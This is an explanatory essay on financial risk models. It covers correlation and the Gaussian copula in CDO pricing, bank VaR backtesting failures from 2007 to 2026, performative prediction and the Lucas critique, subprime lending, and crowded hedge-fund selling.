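A bank holds thousands of assets, and its risk depends on how much their losses coincide. Suppose each of 20 shares has a daily return made up of a market move with a standard deviation of 1% and a movement of its own with a standard deviation of 2%. The variance of one share is 1 + 4 = 5, of which the market accounts for 1, so the correlation between any two shares is 0.2. In an equal portfolio of all 20, the individual movements largely cancel, leaving a variance of 1 + 4/20 = 1.2 and a standard deviation of 1.1%, about half that of a single share.

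If the market's standard deviation rises to 4% in a crisis and nothing else changes, the variance of one share becomes 16 + 4 = 20, and the correlation becomes 16/20 = 0.8. Each share is twice as volatile as before, but the portfolio's standard deviation has risen nearly fourfold, to 4.0%. A risk manager who doubled the volatility of every share but kept the old correlation of 0.2 would calculate a 99% VaR of 5.1% instead of the correct 9.4%. Losses would exceed the lower figure on 10% of days. Each share's sensitivity to the market is unchanged, so a model with market volatility among its inputs would calculate the risk correctly, while one that treats correlation as constant would underestimate it.

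Investors in mortgage securities depended on correlation even more directly. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) pools many loans or bonds and sells slices of the pool. Losses fall on the lowest slice first and reach the top one only if many borrowers default together. Li (1999), in *On Default Correlation*, proposed using a copula, a function that joins the probabilities of separate events into one joint distribution. The market usually used the Gaussian copula, which takes the joint pattern from the normal distribution.

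In its simplest form, each loan gets a hidden score equal to √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × e. M is a normal variable that all the loans share, standing for the state of the economy, e is the loan's own luck, and ρ is the correlation between any two scores. A loan with a 5% probability of default defaults if its score falls in the lowest 5% of the normal curve. Suppose the top slice loses money if more than 20% of a very large pool defaults. The probability of that is:

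| Probability that each loan defaults | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.011% | 4.3% |
| 10% | 2.0% | 14.6% |

Raising the correlation makes a loss on the top slice almost 400 times as likely, although the average loan is no riskier. Doubling the default rate as well raises that to about 1,300 times. Analysts often took correlations from the prices of credit default swaps, a form of insurance against default. That market was less than ten years old, and US house prices had risen for nearly all of its life, so the data came from a period in which few borrowers defaulted together.

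After the crisis, newspapers and magazines blamed the formula. *Valuing CDOs with the Gaussian Copula* collects some of their headlines, such as "The formula that felled Wall Street". In an article by Felix Salmon quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Gaussian copula and financial risk correlation* (2009), Darrell Duffie, a Stanford finance professor who had advised the rating agency Moody's, said that the corporate CDO market relied on the formula almost exclusively. He was talking about company debt, not mortgages. The formula is the same in all four cells of the table above, and with a default rate and a correlation from a housing slump, it would have shown the top slices to be risky.

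The Gaussian copula also has a flaw that better inputs only partly fix, because it makes extreme events independent in the limit. If two assets have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that one suffers an extreme loss given that the other has falls towards zero as the losses become more extreme. Under a t copula with four degrees of freedom, which is based on the Student-t distribution, that probability levels off at about 25% at the same correlation.

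Bianchi, De Luca and Rivieccio (2020), in *CoVaR with volatility clustering, heavy tails and non-linear dependence*, compared four copulas on the share returns of 12 large euro-area banks, each paired with the Euro Stoxx 50 index. After removing changes in volatility, they refitted the copulas on every trading day from January 2007 to March 2020, each time using the latest five years of data. The t copula fitted best in about 88% of the 40,668 cases, and the Gaussian in 0.5%. Fits on neighbouring days share nearly all their data, so they provide less evidence than 40,668 independent fits would. Even so, the banks' extreme losses tended to coincide with the market's more often than a Gaussian copula predicts, in quiet years as well as in crises.

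## How bank risk models performed in crises since 2007

Short windows, heavy tails and rising correlations all increase the number of exceptions, the days on which a bank loses more than its VaR. Banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements have to count these exceptions, under rules that date back to the 1996 *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* by the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors. A sound 99% VaR model averages about 2.5 exceptions in 250 days. Jorion, a finance professor, uses the same benchmark and adds that too many exceptions should lead a risk manager to re-examine the models.

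One year is a short test. If exceptions are independent, their number follows a binomial distribution, which gives these probabilities for models of different quality:

| True share of days with an exception | 4 or fewer in 250 days (no penalty) | 5 to 9 (higher multiplier) | 10 or more (highest multiplier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (sound model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
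| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model that produces exceptions at twice the proper rate avoids any penalty 44% of the time, and a sound model is penalized about one year in nine. Very high counts are much clearer evidence of a flawed model. The probability that a sound model has 13 or more exceptions rounds to zero in Basel's table, which the Saudi central bank reprints in *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*.

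The count also leaves out timing. Three exceptions spread over a year count the same as three on consecutive days, although a bank loses its capital much faster in the second case. According to *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026), this is a particular weakness in crises, and most tests since Christoffersen's 1998 work have been designed to correct it. Christoffersen's test compares how often an exception follows another exception with how often one follows an ordinary day. Under a sound model, both rates are 1%.

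### 2007 to 2009

The market for US mortgage securities seized up in the third quarter of 2007. UBS reported 16 exceptions at the 99% level, its first since 1998, according to *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*. A sound model would average fewer than one a quarter. Credit Suisse had seven, after two in the first half of the year.

US banks' exception counts have to be judged differently because, as *Exceptions to the rule* explains, most of these banks published a 95% VaR, which losses should exceed about three times a quarter. Bear Stearns reported ten exceptions, which a sound 95% model would produce in about one quarter in a thousand. Goldman Sachs reported five, which would happen in about one quarter in five. Lehman Brothers reported three, about the number expected from a sound model, and went bankrupt a year later. A backtest covers one-day losses on trading positions, so it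 doesn't measure the risk that a bank will fail because lenders stop funding it.

The banks gave different explanations. Some blamed unusually high volatility. Merrill Lynch admitted its VaR had "significantly underestimated actual losses", and Credit Suisse said it would build higher correlations into its models. Campbell reported in *A VAR, VAR better thing?* that many banks conceded their models had not predicted how likely, fast or severe the crisis would be.

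Deutsche Bank (2019) has one of the longer public records of VaR exceptions. It had 12 at the 99% level in 2007, 35 in 2008 and one in 2009. If its losses had been normally distributed, 35 exceptions would mean that their standard deviation was, on average over the year, a little more than twice what the VaR implied. The bank attributed most of the 35 to extreme market events, but said it was also re-evaluating its assumptions. It still considered the model appropriate "under normal market conditions".

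For 2009, the bank credited both its improvements to the model and the return of more normal markets. The period of data it used may be a third reason. In 2018 the bank was estimating VaR from the latest 261 trading days, weighted equally. If it did the same in 2009, most of that year's forecasts drew on the worst months of the crisis, so they would have been high just as markets calmed down.

Deutsche Bank also ran stress tests, which calculate losses under scenarios harsher than VaR covers. During 2008 it recalibrated the scenarios to the events of 2007 and early 2008. But several market moves later that year were even larger, and the scenarios did not account for how hard it would become to sell convertible bonds, loans and credit derivatives.

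### Why the banks' forecasts lagged

Published counts don't show what a better model would have done. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) uses confidential daily data from five large US banks to compare each bank's 99% VaR with two simple alternatives, historical simulation and a GARCH model with normally distributed shocks. Both alternatives were fitted to the latest two years of the bank's own trading results. The table gives the share of days with an exception, with the crisis period starting in June 2007.

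| Bank | Bank's VaR, before the crisis | Bank's VaR, crisis | Historical simulation, crisis | GARCH, crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 4.0% | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 10.0% | 6.8% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.4% | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 5.1% | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 2.7% | 5.1% | 3.1% |

Before the crisis, the banks' VaR was too high, on average roughly twice the loss they exceeded on only 1% of days. This was partly because the reported results included fees and interest, which are usually positive, while VaR covered only price changes. The same mismatch makes the crisis figures look better than they should.

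Over the calm and crisis years combined, the exception rates of four of the five banks did not differ significantly from 1%, because too few exceptions in the calm years offset too many in the crisis. But tests for clustering rejected all five banks' models.

The banks' VaR took months to catch up with markets that had changed in weeks. The banks' models used between one and five years of market history, and the data were about a month old on average. O'Brien and Szerszen separated the fast movements in each series from the slow ones. In the crisis, movements that played out within a quarter accounted for between 80% and 98% of the variation in the size of daily gains and losses, but between 10% and 22% of the variation in the banks' VaR.

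GARCH adjusts to changes in volatility within days, and it made the largest difference at the two banks whose models did worst. At bank 2, it cut the exception rate from 10.0% to 3.4%. This suggests that most of that bank's exceptions occurred because its own model did not adjust to the higher volatility already visible in recent losses. But GARCH still produced two to three times too many exceptions at every bank, and it overreacted after single very large losses. At bank 5, the bank's own VaR did slightly better, perhaps because it reflected current positions, while the GARCH model used only past results.

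Heavier tails did not reliably help. At bank 2, a GARCH model with Student-t shocks had exceptions on 7.1% of days, twice the rate of the normal version. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, a very large loss is more likely even when volatility hasn't risen, so the model raises its volatility forecast less after one. The normal version's larger increase was more useful in this case.

Forecasts of the size of extreme losses also became less accurate. O'Brien and Szerszen estimated expected shortfall with a GARCH model whose tail came from extreme value theory. Before the crisis, average losses on days with an exception were 1% to 19% larger than the model forecast, compared with 20% to 83% larger during the crisis.

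Berkowitz and O'Brien had earlier found the same pattern at six US banks from 1998 to 2000. Forecasts were cautious in normal times, and exceptions clustered after Russia's default in August 1998. Using a longer sample, O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017) found in *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* that banks' VaR was too high again after the 2007–2009 crisis.

### March 2020

Abboud and colleagues at the Federal Reserve collected data from nine systemically important banks on the market crash at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In the first quarter of 2020, these banks had 57 exceptions (days when losses exceeded the model's 99% value-at-risk), an average of 6.3 each. A sound model would average 0.6 in a quarter of about 62 trading days. Losses on the exception days came to $6.3 billion, including $2.3 billion from credit and $1.7 billion from interest rates. Credit positions contributed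 to 50 of the 57 exceptions.

To test whether better models would have performed well, Abboud and colleagues built a portfolio with equal parts of the S&P 500, US Treasury bonds and US corporate bonds. They ran several standard 99% VaR models on the whole portfolio and on each part separately. The table shows the number of exceptions in the quarter.

| Model | S&P 500 | Treasury bonds | Corporate bonds | Whole portfolio |
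|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 8 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| GARCH, coefficients fixed in 2019 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| GARCH, coefficients fixed in 2019, data a week old | 8 | 2 | 8 | 11 |
| GARCH, coefficients re-estimated every two weeks | 5 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| GARCH, coefficients re-estimated daily | 5 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

Comparing these models gives an informal test of the two kinds of shift. A GARCH model with fixed coefficients responds to the latest return and the previous variance, but it still applies the 2019 rule to them, so it can handle a covariate shift but not a concept shift. Re-estimating the coefficients lets the rule change too. On the whole portfolio, the fixed model did no better than historical simulation, and re-estimating removed three of the nine exceptions. On the separate parts, the fixed model had one or two fewer exceptions than historical simulation, and re-estimating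 removed one more.

Neither version comes near 0.6. A sound model would have six or more exceptions in about four of every 100,000 quarters. The models differ by only one to three exceptions in a single episode, so their ranking is less certain than the fact that they all failed.

Re-estimation could help even if the true rule had never changed. The 2019 coefficients came from a calm year with few large shocks, so they may simply have been inaccurate, and the March data may have corrected them. To look for an actual change, Abboud and colleagues compared the coefficients before and after the crash. In their model,

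tomorrow's variance = constant + α × (today's unexpected return)² + β × today's variance

| Estimated from the previous 261 days, as of | α (standard error) | β (standard error) | α + β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2020 | 0.286 (0.069) | 0.587 (0.065) | 0.873 |
| 28 March 2020 | 0.394 (0.105) | 0.602 (0.072) | 0.996 |

A larger α makes the forecast react more strongly to a shock. Suppose the model estimates today's volatility at 0.5% and the portfolio then unexpectedly loses 3%. Without the constant, which is close to zero, the first set of coefficients gives a next-day 99% VaR of 3.8%, and the second gives 4.5%.

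The sum α + β determines how long the effect of a shock lasts. About a quarter of the extra variance is expected to remain after ten days under the old coefficients, compared with 96% under the new ones. If the new coefficients were right, a bank using the old ones would have lowered its VaR much too early.

The standard errors are too large to settle whether the GARCH coefficients were stable between the two dates. The 95% interval for α runs from about 0.15 to 0.42 on the first date and from 0.19 to 0.60 on the second, so each interval contains the other estimate. The two samples share all but about 15 of their 261 days, which makes the increase of 0.108 harder to attribute to chance than if they were independent, when it would be less than one standard error. But those 15 days were among the most extreme on record, and a few extreme returns can move GARCH coefficients a long way even when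 the underlying process is stable.

More elaborate models also performed poorly. *Multi-Transformer* (2021) used a 99.5% VaR to test forecasts of S&P volatility from GARCH models and from hybrids of GARCH and neural networks. Most of the models failed the backtest in 2020. Over 2016 to 2020, only three passed both tests, and all three were new hybrids that the study proposed. A fourth new hybrid failed.

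### Unusual markets or bad models?

Regulators decided that flaws in the models were not the main cause of the backtesting exceptions in March 2020. At first US regulators let banks keep their capital multipliers from the end of 2019, which spared them a $3.3 billion increase in requirements, about 9% of the total for market risk. Later they excluded every exception between 6 and 27 March from the count. The Bank of England's *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020) also cited exceptional volatility and let banks offset the higher multiplier by reducing another part of their capital requirement.

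There is good evidence that markets were unusual in March 2020. The VIX's largest one-day rise that month was 24.9 points, 3.6 times the 99th-percentile daily rise of 2007 to 2009. The S&P 500's largest one-day fall was 12%, twice the 1st-percentile daily fall of the earlier crisis. These comparisons exaggerate the difference because they set the worst day of 2020 against a day that was bad, but not the worst, in the earlier crisis. The S&P 500 fell 9% on one day in October 2008, so its worst fall in 2020 was about a third larger.

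The Federal Reserve's stress scenario, published a month before the crash, was also inaccurate. It had the 10-year Treasury yield falling by 0.6 percentage points, but the yield fell by 1.34. For investment-grade credit, however, the scenario was considerably harsher than what happened.

Abboud and colleagues argue that the banks' models had no serious deficiency because they averaged 6.3 exceptions, close to the six of the best GARCH model. But losses exceeded that GARCH model's VaR about ten times as often as they should have, so the comparison suggests only that the banks' models were about as good as a sensible textbook model. It may even overstate how good they were. As Abboud and colleagues acknowledge, banks have a reason to set VaR too high, and that habit probably reduced their exceptions in March.

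High volatility does not cause exceptions by itself. In the toy market, a model with recent volatility among its inputs has exceptions on 1% of days at any level of volatility. Exceptions become more frequent only if the market moves in a way the model doesn't capture. Volatility may rise faster than the model can adjust, the same recent volatility may lead to larger losses than before, or prices may keep moving in the direction that causes losses. Each case depends on both the market and the model, so "unusual markets" and "bad models" are compatible explanations. The change in GARCH coefficients that Abboud and colleagues report as evidence of unusual markets is also a concept shift that left the old model wrong.

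A better forecaster could have avoided some exceptions with the information available at the time. The first large losses of a crash may be impossible to foresee, but the later ones are harder to excuse. If five of a typical bank's six exceptions fell within the 16 trading days that regulators excluded, and losses were normally distributed around zero, volatility would have had to be nearly five times what the VaR assumed throughout those three weeks, when markets were already plainly turbulent. Slow models probably account for part of this, and so do one-directional losses, since credit spreads widened sharply over the period. In the GARCH results, re-estimation removed three of nine exceptions on the test portfolio, which gives a rough idea of the share that was avoidable.

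Abboud and colleagues describe the multiplier as a buffer against errors in a model's tail and against return distributions that change over time, as they did in March 2020. Excluding that month's exceptions leaves a test of how the models perform in ordinary markets, where their VaR is usually too high.

Another argument for relief doesn't depend on whether the models were sound. Raising capital requirements while banks are losing money may lead them to lend and trade less, which would deepen the downturn. Banks were also in better shape in March 2020 than the exceptions suggest. Backtests leave out new trades, and the profits on those more than made up for the losses on old positions. In 2008, by contrast, trading had dried up and banks suffered large actual losses. A regulator could reasonably waive the penalty in 2020 for these reasons and still count the exceptions as evidence against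 the models.

### From 2020 to 2026

US banks had 207 exceptions in the first quarter of 2020, according to *US banks notch most VAR overshoots since pandemic*. Thirty-two bank holding companies were subject to the rule at the time, so the average was 6.5 each. If their models had been sound, they would have had about 20 exceptions in total.

The next peak came in the second quarter of 2025, when panic over US tariffs moved markets and banks had 34 exceptions. That was the highest number in five years, but less than twice what sound models would produce if the rule still covered about as many banks. JP Morgan lost a combined $188 million on its two exception days, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty*. This was its third cluster of exceptions in a row, and the Federal Reserve raised the bank's multiplier to 3.5, the level for six exceptions in 250 days.

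*Goldman tripped up by VAR in Q4* reports that only three US banks, Goldman Sachs, BNY and Citizens, had any exceptions in the fourth quarter of 2025. If all 32 banks' models had been accurate, about 15 banks would have had at least one. So few exceptions suggest that VaR was again too high in calm conditions, as O'Brien and Szerszen found it had been before 2007.

Large US banks had VaR exceptions again in the first quarter of 2026. Walker (2026), in *Wall Street giants rack up VAR breaches*, counted three at Goldman Sachs and two each at JP Morgan and Bank of America, and Morgan Stanley also had losses beyond its VaR. Goldman's multiplier rose above 3 for the first time in more than a decade. Three exceptions alone would not have raised it, but Goldman also had two in the second quarter of 2025 and one in the fourth, for a total of six in four quarters.

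Buttle reported that Bank of America and Goldman Sachs both received higher multipliers after exceptions at US banks more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026. The growth rate alone is weak evidence that the models were failing. If the previous quarter had almost as few exceptions as the end of 2025, the total could double and still be below the 20 or so that sound models would produce.

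## When people respond to the models

When a bank's VaR nears its limit, the bank usually sells some of its holdings, which moves the prices its model is meant to forecast. One bank's sales rarely matter much. But if many institutions rely on similar models, their reactions become part of the process that generates the data, and a relationship between inputs and outcomes that held while few people used it may stop holding once many do.

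### The Lucas critique and performative prediction

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a similar argument about the statistical models that governments used to choose policies. Past data might show that unemployment falls when inflation rises. But if a government raises inflation on purpose to create jobs, workers may come to expect it and ask for higher wages, and the jobs may never appear. The link in the past data was real, but it depended on people's expectations, which the policy changed.

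The probability of an outcome, P(y|x; rule), depends on both the inputs and the rule people are responding to. Past data show only P(y|x; old rule). Changing the rule can therefore cause a concept shift, and collecting more data under the old rule won't reveal it.

Machine-learning researchers study the same problem under the name "performative prediction", which Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. A model is performative if its use affects the outcomes it predicts. Write θ for the model's parameters. Ordinary training looks for the θ that minimises the average loss on data from a fixed distribution P. For a performative model, the loss in use is

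E_P(θ)[loss(θ)]

where P(θ) is the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes once people are using that model. Changing θ changes the forecasts and also the data against which they will be judged.

*Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) simulates lending. Among low-income applicants, 30% would become homeowners without a loan and 81% with one. If lenders approve 30% of these applicants, the share who become homeowners is 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 81%, or 45%, and a model trained on this history predicts that a low-income applicant will probably not own a home. If lenders see the predictions and approve 90% of the group to help them, the share of homeowners rises to 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 81%, or 76%, so the prediction is now wrong for about three applicants in four. The applicants have not changed, so there is no covariate shift.

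The obvious response is to retrain the model on the new outcomes. This may or may not settle down. Suppose that a lender charges more interest when it forecasts a higher default rate, and that the extra interest makes some borrowers default:

actual default rate = 2% + 0.5 × forecast default rate

Suppose the default rate is 2% plus 0.5 times the forecast. A forecast of 2% then leads to a default rate of 3%. Retraining raises the forecast to 3%, which leads to a default rate of 3.5%, and further rounds bring both figures toward 4%. At 4%, the forecast is exactly right, but borrowers default twice as often as they would have if the forecast had been zero. If the 0.5 were 1.1, each retraining would raise the default rate further and the forecast would always be too low. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches an equilibrium if the data respond weakly enough to the model.

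### How a credit score came to mean a riskier borrower

The best-documented financial case is the US market for subprime mortgages, home loans to people with weak credit records. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (2009), Rajan, Seru and Vig studied loans issued from 1997 to 2006 that lenders had packaged and sold to investors, a practice called securitisation. Lenders sold about 30% of new subprime loans this way in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006.

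A lender can collect hard and soft information about an applicant. Hard information is what the lender can record and prove to others, such as a credit score or the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. Soft information is what a loan officer finds out by asking questions, such as whether the applicant's job is secure or the appraisal of the house looks inflated. Collecting soft information costs money, and the lender can't prove to a buyer of the loan what it found or even that it looked, so the loan's sale price depends only on hard information.

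Suppose a group of applicants all have the same low credit score. Four-fifths are sound borrowers, who default 5% of the time, and the rest are shaky borrowers, who default 40% of the time. A $600 check on each applicant identifies the shaky ones, and each loan to one of them loses its owner $10,000 on average. A lender that keeps every loan avoids 0.2 × $10,000, or $2,000, in losses per applicant by checking. If it keeps 70% of its loans, as in 1997, and breaks even on the ones it sells, it avoids $1,400, which is still more than the check costs. If it keeps 15%, as in 2006, it avoids only $300, so it stops checking and accepts everyone in the group. The default rate among its borrowers then rises from 5% to 12%, although the recorded scores haven't changed.

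Soft information is a hidden variable here, like the market regimes described earlier, so a model that uses only the score faces a concept shift. This can happen even when investors aren't naive. In the theoretical model of Rajan and colleagues, buyers know that lenders have stopped checking and pay less for the loans, but no single lender gains by checking again because buyers can't tell that it has.

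The first piece of evidence is how lenders set interest rates. If a lender uses soft information, two borrowers with the same score will often pay different rates. Rajan and colleagues regressed the interest rate on the credit score and the loan-to-value ratio, separately for each year. These two variables explained about 3% of the variation in rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006, with the fastest increase after 2000. The standard deviation of rates among borrowers with the same score also shrank, by about 7% a year at scores below 600, where soft information is most useful, and by 2.5% a year at higher scores.

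Defaults also became harder to forecast, which suggests that the higher R² didn't come from credit scores becoming better measures of risk. The researchers fitted a default model to loans issued from 1997 to 2000, using the score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate and the type of loan, and used it to forecast how many later borrowers would default within two years. The forecasts were too low for every year from 2001 to 2006, and the error grew each year. Among loans issued in 2004, the model forecast that about 6% would default, and 13.9% did. The errors were larger for borrowers with low scores and, from 2003, for those who hadn't documented their income and assets in full. A loan officer would have learned the most from talking to these borrowers.

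The placebo test checks whether a default model would have failed anyway on loans issued after its training data. The researchers fitted models to loans with incomplete documentation from 1997 and 1998 and forecast defaults on 1999 loans, then added a year of data and forecast defaults on 2000 loans. Lenders were still keeping most of their loans in those years, and the average error was close to zero. For loans with full documentation, the model was also about right for 1999, but its forecast for 2000 was 1.8 percentage points too low. These results are reassuring, but two years are too few to be conclusive.

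Falling house prices are the main rival explanation. When prices fall, a borrower in difficulty can't avoid default by selling the house, and US prices fell before many of the 2005 and 2006 loans were two years old. Rajan and colleagues therefore refitted the model each year on all earlier loans, then added the change in state house prices over the two years after each loan was made.

| Default model | Underprediction, loans issued in 2005 | Underprediction, loans issued in 2006 |
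|---|---|---|
| Fitted once, to loans from 1997–2000 | 14.7 points | 25.5 points |
| Refitted to all loans issued up to the year before | 8.3 points | 15.1 points |
| Refitted, with later house prices as an input | 4.9 points | 6.1 points |

The error in the third row is 59% of the error in the second for 2005 and 40% for 2006. Both rows make the model look better than it could have been at the time. Refitting it on loans issued in 2005 requires knowing which of them defaulted by the end of 2007, so nobody could have done it in time to judge a loan application in 2006. The third row also uses house prices that nobody knew yet.

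The surviving half may also overstate the change in lending. House prices rose in nearly all of the years used to fit the model, so its estimate of what happens when they fall is an extrapolation. If defaults rise much faster once borrowers owe more than their houses are worth, the model would underpredict them, and the error would look like a loss of soft information. The researchers also accept that falling prices and careless lending may have made each other worse. The errors for loans issued from 2001 to 2004 are better evidence of a change in lending, because national house prices did not fall within two years of those loans, and adding prices to the model made little difference.

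Even so, the theory fits 2001 and 2002 less well than the later years. In those two years, the model underpredicted defaults about as much on fully documented loans as on the others, although soft information should matter less when a lender already has proof of income. A weak economy might explain part of the error, since the model had no measure of unemployment.

All of the figures above come from the 2009 draft of the study. The published version, by Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), reaches the same conclusions and adds that the interest rate became a worse predictor of default as securitisation increased. That makes sense if the rate had once reflected what the loan officer knew. A default model that used the interest rate had been getting soft information indirectly, and it lost that information without any change in the format of its data.

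The study measures the spread of securitisation, not of default models, so it doesn't directly show how far the models were responsible. The two spread together because investors buying thousands of loans they had never examined needed a way to price them from recorded variables. The rating agency Standard & Poor's used such a model, and in November 2007 it raised its predicted defaults for loans without documentation by about 60%. Reliance on these models seems to have made it profitable to stop checking, but the study doesn't separate that effect from other reasons for selling loans.

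### How similar positions turn into forced selling

Mortgage lenders took years to change their behaviour, but in share markets the response can take hours, because many funds borrow to invest and must sell when they lose money.

Suppose a fund holds $100 of shares, bought with $25 of its own money and $75 of borrowed money, so its leverage is 4. If the shares fall 2%, they are worth $98 and the fund's own money is down to $23. To bring its leverage back to 4, it can hold only $92 of shares, so it has to sell $6 worth, about 6% of its holdings.

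If this fund is the only one with these shares, its sales hardly affect the price. A trade is crowded when many funds hold the same positions. Suppose that so many do that their combined sales push the price down another 1%. That loss forces them to sell half as much again, which lowers the price by a further 0.5%, and so on. The total fall is

2% + 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + … = 4%

or twice the original shock. If only a tenth as many funds held the shares, each round would be a twentieth of the one before and the total would be 2.1%. If each round were as large as the last, the fall would continue until someone outside the group decided to buy.

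A risk model fitted before the trade became crowded would predict that such shocks lead to falls of about 2.1%. The price history may not show that the figure is now 4%, because nobody has to sell in calm markets. Low past volatility similarly concealed pressure on the Swiss franc.

Risk models can force sales even without losses. Volatility-control funds, for example, hold fewer shares when forecast volatility rises. A $100 million fund with a daily volatility target of 0.5% holds $50 million of shares when it forecasts a market volatility of 1%. If the forecast rises to 2%, the fund must sell $25 million of shares, whichever way prices have moved. A bank with a fixed VaR limit may likewise have to sell when its volatility forecast rises.

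This complicates the earlier comparison of bank models, in which GARCH often had fewer exceptions than the banks' own slower VaR. If only one bank had switched to a faster model, prices would probably have been the same, but if all of them had switched, they would have cut their positions sooner and at the same time, and prices might have fallen further. A backtest can't measure this effect because it uses past prices, which come from a market in which the banks used other models.

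### August 2007

The computer-driven share strategy that Khandani and Lo simulated lost 6.85% in three days in August 2007 and regained most of it on the fourth. Funds that ran such strategies with borrowed money lost much more. Positions four times as large would have lost about 27%, and a fund that reduced its positions on the third day would have missed most of the recovery.

Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund or bank trading desk had to sell a portfolio of this type quickly, possibly to meet a demand from its lenders or to reduce risk. Unwinding it lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned and raised the prices of shares they had sold short. The other funds' losses then triggered their own rules for cutting positions. On this account, the funds lost money because they held similar portfolios, as any group of investors might, and their use of computer models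 was almost incidental.

The sudden rebound supports this explanation. If bad news about the companies had moved prices, there would have been little reason for them to move back within days, whereas pressure from forced selling ends when the selling does. But Khandani and Lo did not have records of the funds' trades. They used public share prices to simulate a strategy, measured its losses, and inferred that a forced sale had caused them.

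### August to November 2026

Hedge funds had another run of simultaneous losses in 2026. Many of the figures come from Goldman Sachs, whose prime brokerage desk lends to hedge funds and handles their trades. The desk can therefore estimate its clients' returns and sales within a day, but those clients are only part of the industry.

Shares linked to artificial intelligence fell sharply in July. On 19 August, another shock hit systematic long-short funds, which use algorithms to choose which shares to buy and which to sell short. The funds had lost 1.4% by early afternoon, their worst day in more than two years, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in Chinese in 董's *7级地震之后一定还有余震*. A Morgan Stanley index of momentum trades, which buy recent winners and short recent losers, fell more than 4% for the first time in at least five years, while the S&P 500 rose.

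The losses in October were broader. Goldman tracks stock pickers, systematic funds and multi-strategy funds, which combine many kinds of trade. *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026) reports that from the pandemic to the end of 2025, the three groups never all lost more than 0.8% on the same day. In 2026 this had happened three times by mid-October, on 4 February, 28 July and 15 October. A week later, on 22 October, all three lost more than 1%, according to Reuters figures in Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst daily losses since Covid as tech rout deepens*. Systematic funds lost 2% that week, their worst since 2024, and Goldman's clients sold $20 billion of technology shares in two weeks, according to Reuters' *Trend hedge funds saw worst week since 2024 as AI stocks fell* (2026).

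Figures from PivotalPath, a separate research firm, are consistent with this. Its index of market-neutral funds, which try to earn returns that don't depend on the market, lost 2.48% in October, while the S&P 500 lost 0.87%. Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October* reported that this was the index's worst October on record.

On 5 November the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 6.4%, its largest fall since March 2020. Hedge funds that trade shares cut risk that week at the fastest pace in more than a decade, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds cut equity risk at fastest pace in a decade*. In the week to 20 November, hedge funds lost more than 3%, which Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025 amid AI selloff* describes as their worst week since the previous year's tariff panic.

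These were bad weeks in a year that had been good for many of the funds. Systematic funds were still up 18.7% for the year on 23 October. Hedge funds as a whole gained 1.1% in August, according to Institutional Investor's *Washington Gave Macro Hedge Funds a Lot to Work With in August*. Some large firms that trade by computer model also made money in October. According to Bloomberg figures in Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends*, DE Shaw's Composite fund gained 0.7% and Quantedge gained 7.2%, while the multi-strategy firms Balyasny and Millennium lost 3.4% and 2.3%.

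### Was it crowding?

Commentators mostly blamed these losses on crowding. Bruno Schneller, an investment manager quoted in *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week*, said that much of the industry had "effectively been trading the same underlying theme". The figures do show that different kinds of fund lost money on the same days more often than before. If such days came at random and at a constant rate, the chance that all three Goldman counted fell in 2026 would be about 1 in 500. But Goldman probably chose the 0.8% threshold after seeing the losses, which makes the pattern look more striking than it is.

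Funds can also lose money at the same time without anyone selling. In the earlier example of 20 shares, a more volatile market raised the correlation between the shares from 0.2 to 0.8, even though each share responded to the market as it had before. Funds that all owned some AI shares would have lost money together when those shares fell, even if none of the funds had traded.

August offers better evidence, because the momentum trades lost heavily while the market rose. But part of the loss may simply have come from short positions in the vaccine maker Moderna, whose share price nearly tripled that day after good results from a trial of a skin cancer treatment. A fund with 0.5% of its money in such a position would have lost nearly 1% of its value. The reports don't give the number of funds that held one.

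Goldman's sales data show that funds were reducing their positions together. In October, most of the selling came from funds closing existing positions, not from new bets against AI companies. Losses and risk limits could have forced them out, but managers could also have changed their minds. They had some reason to, since Meta had just said that it would need to raise more money for its AI investments. The clearest forced sale came in July, when Situational Awareness, a heavily indebted AI fund, had to sell most of its listed shares to Citadel at a steep discount, as 董 recounts. But it was a thematic fund, and there is no sign that a risk model forced the sale.

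Volatility-control funds had sold about $400 billion of shares since mid-October, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility* on 25 November. This is the largest number and also among the least certain, because nobody sees all of these funds' trades, and analysts commonly estimate them by applying an assumed trading rule to the market's recent volatility. If this figure was estimated that way, it isn't evidence that rising volatility caused the selling, because the calculation assumes that it did. The same article's figure of $68 billion for sales by trend-following funds is a Goldman forecast for the following five trading days.

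Prices rebounded quickly in 2007, which made forced selling a plausible explanation. That kind of rebound was also missing in October 2026, when US shares kept losing net buyers for weeks. Crowding probably made the falls in AI shares worse, but how much worse is unknown. Estimating this would require the funds' actual positions and the limits that made them sell, which outsiders can't see.

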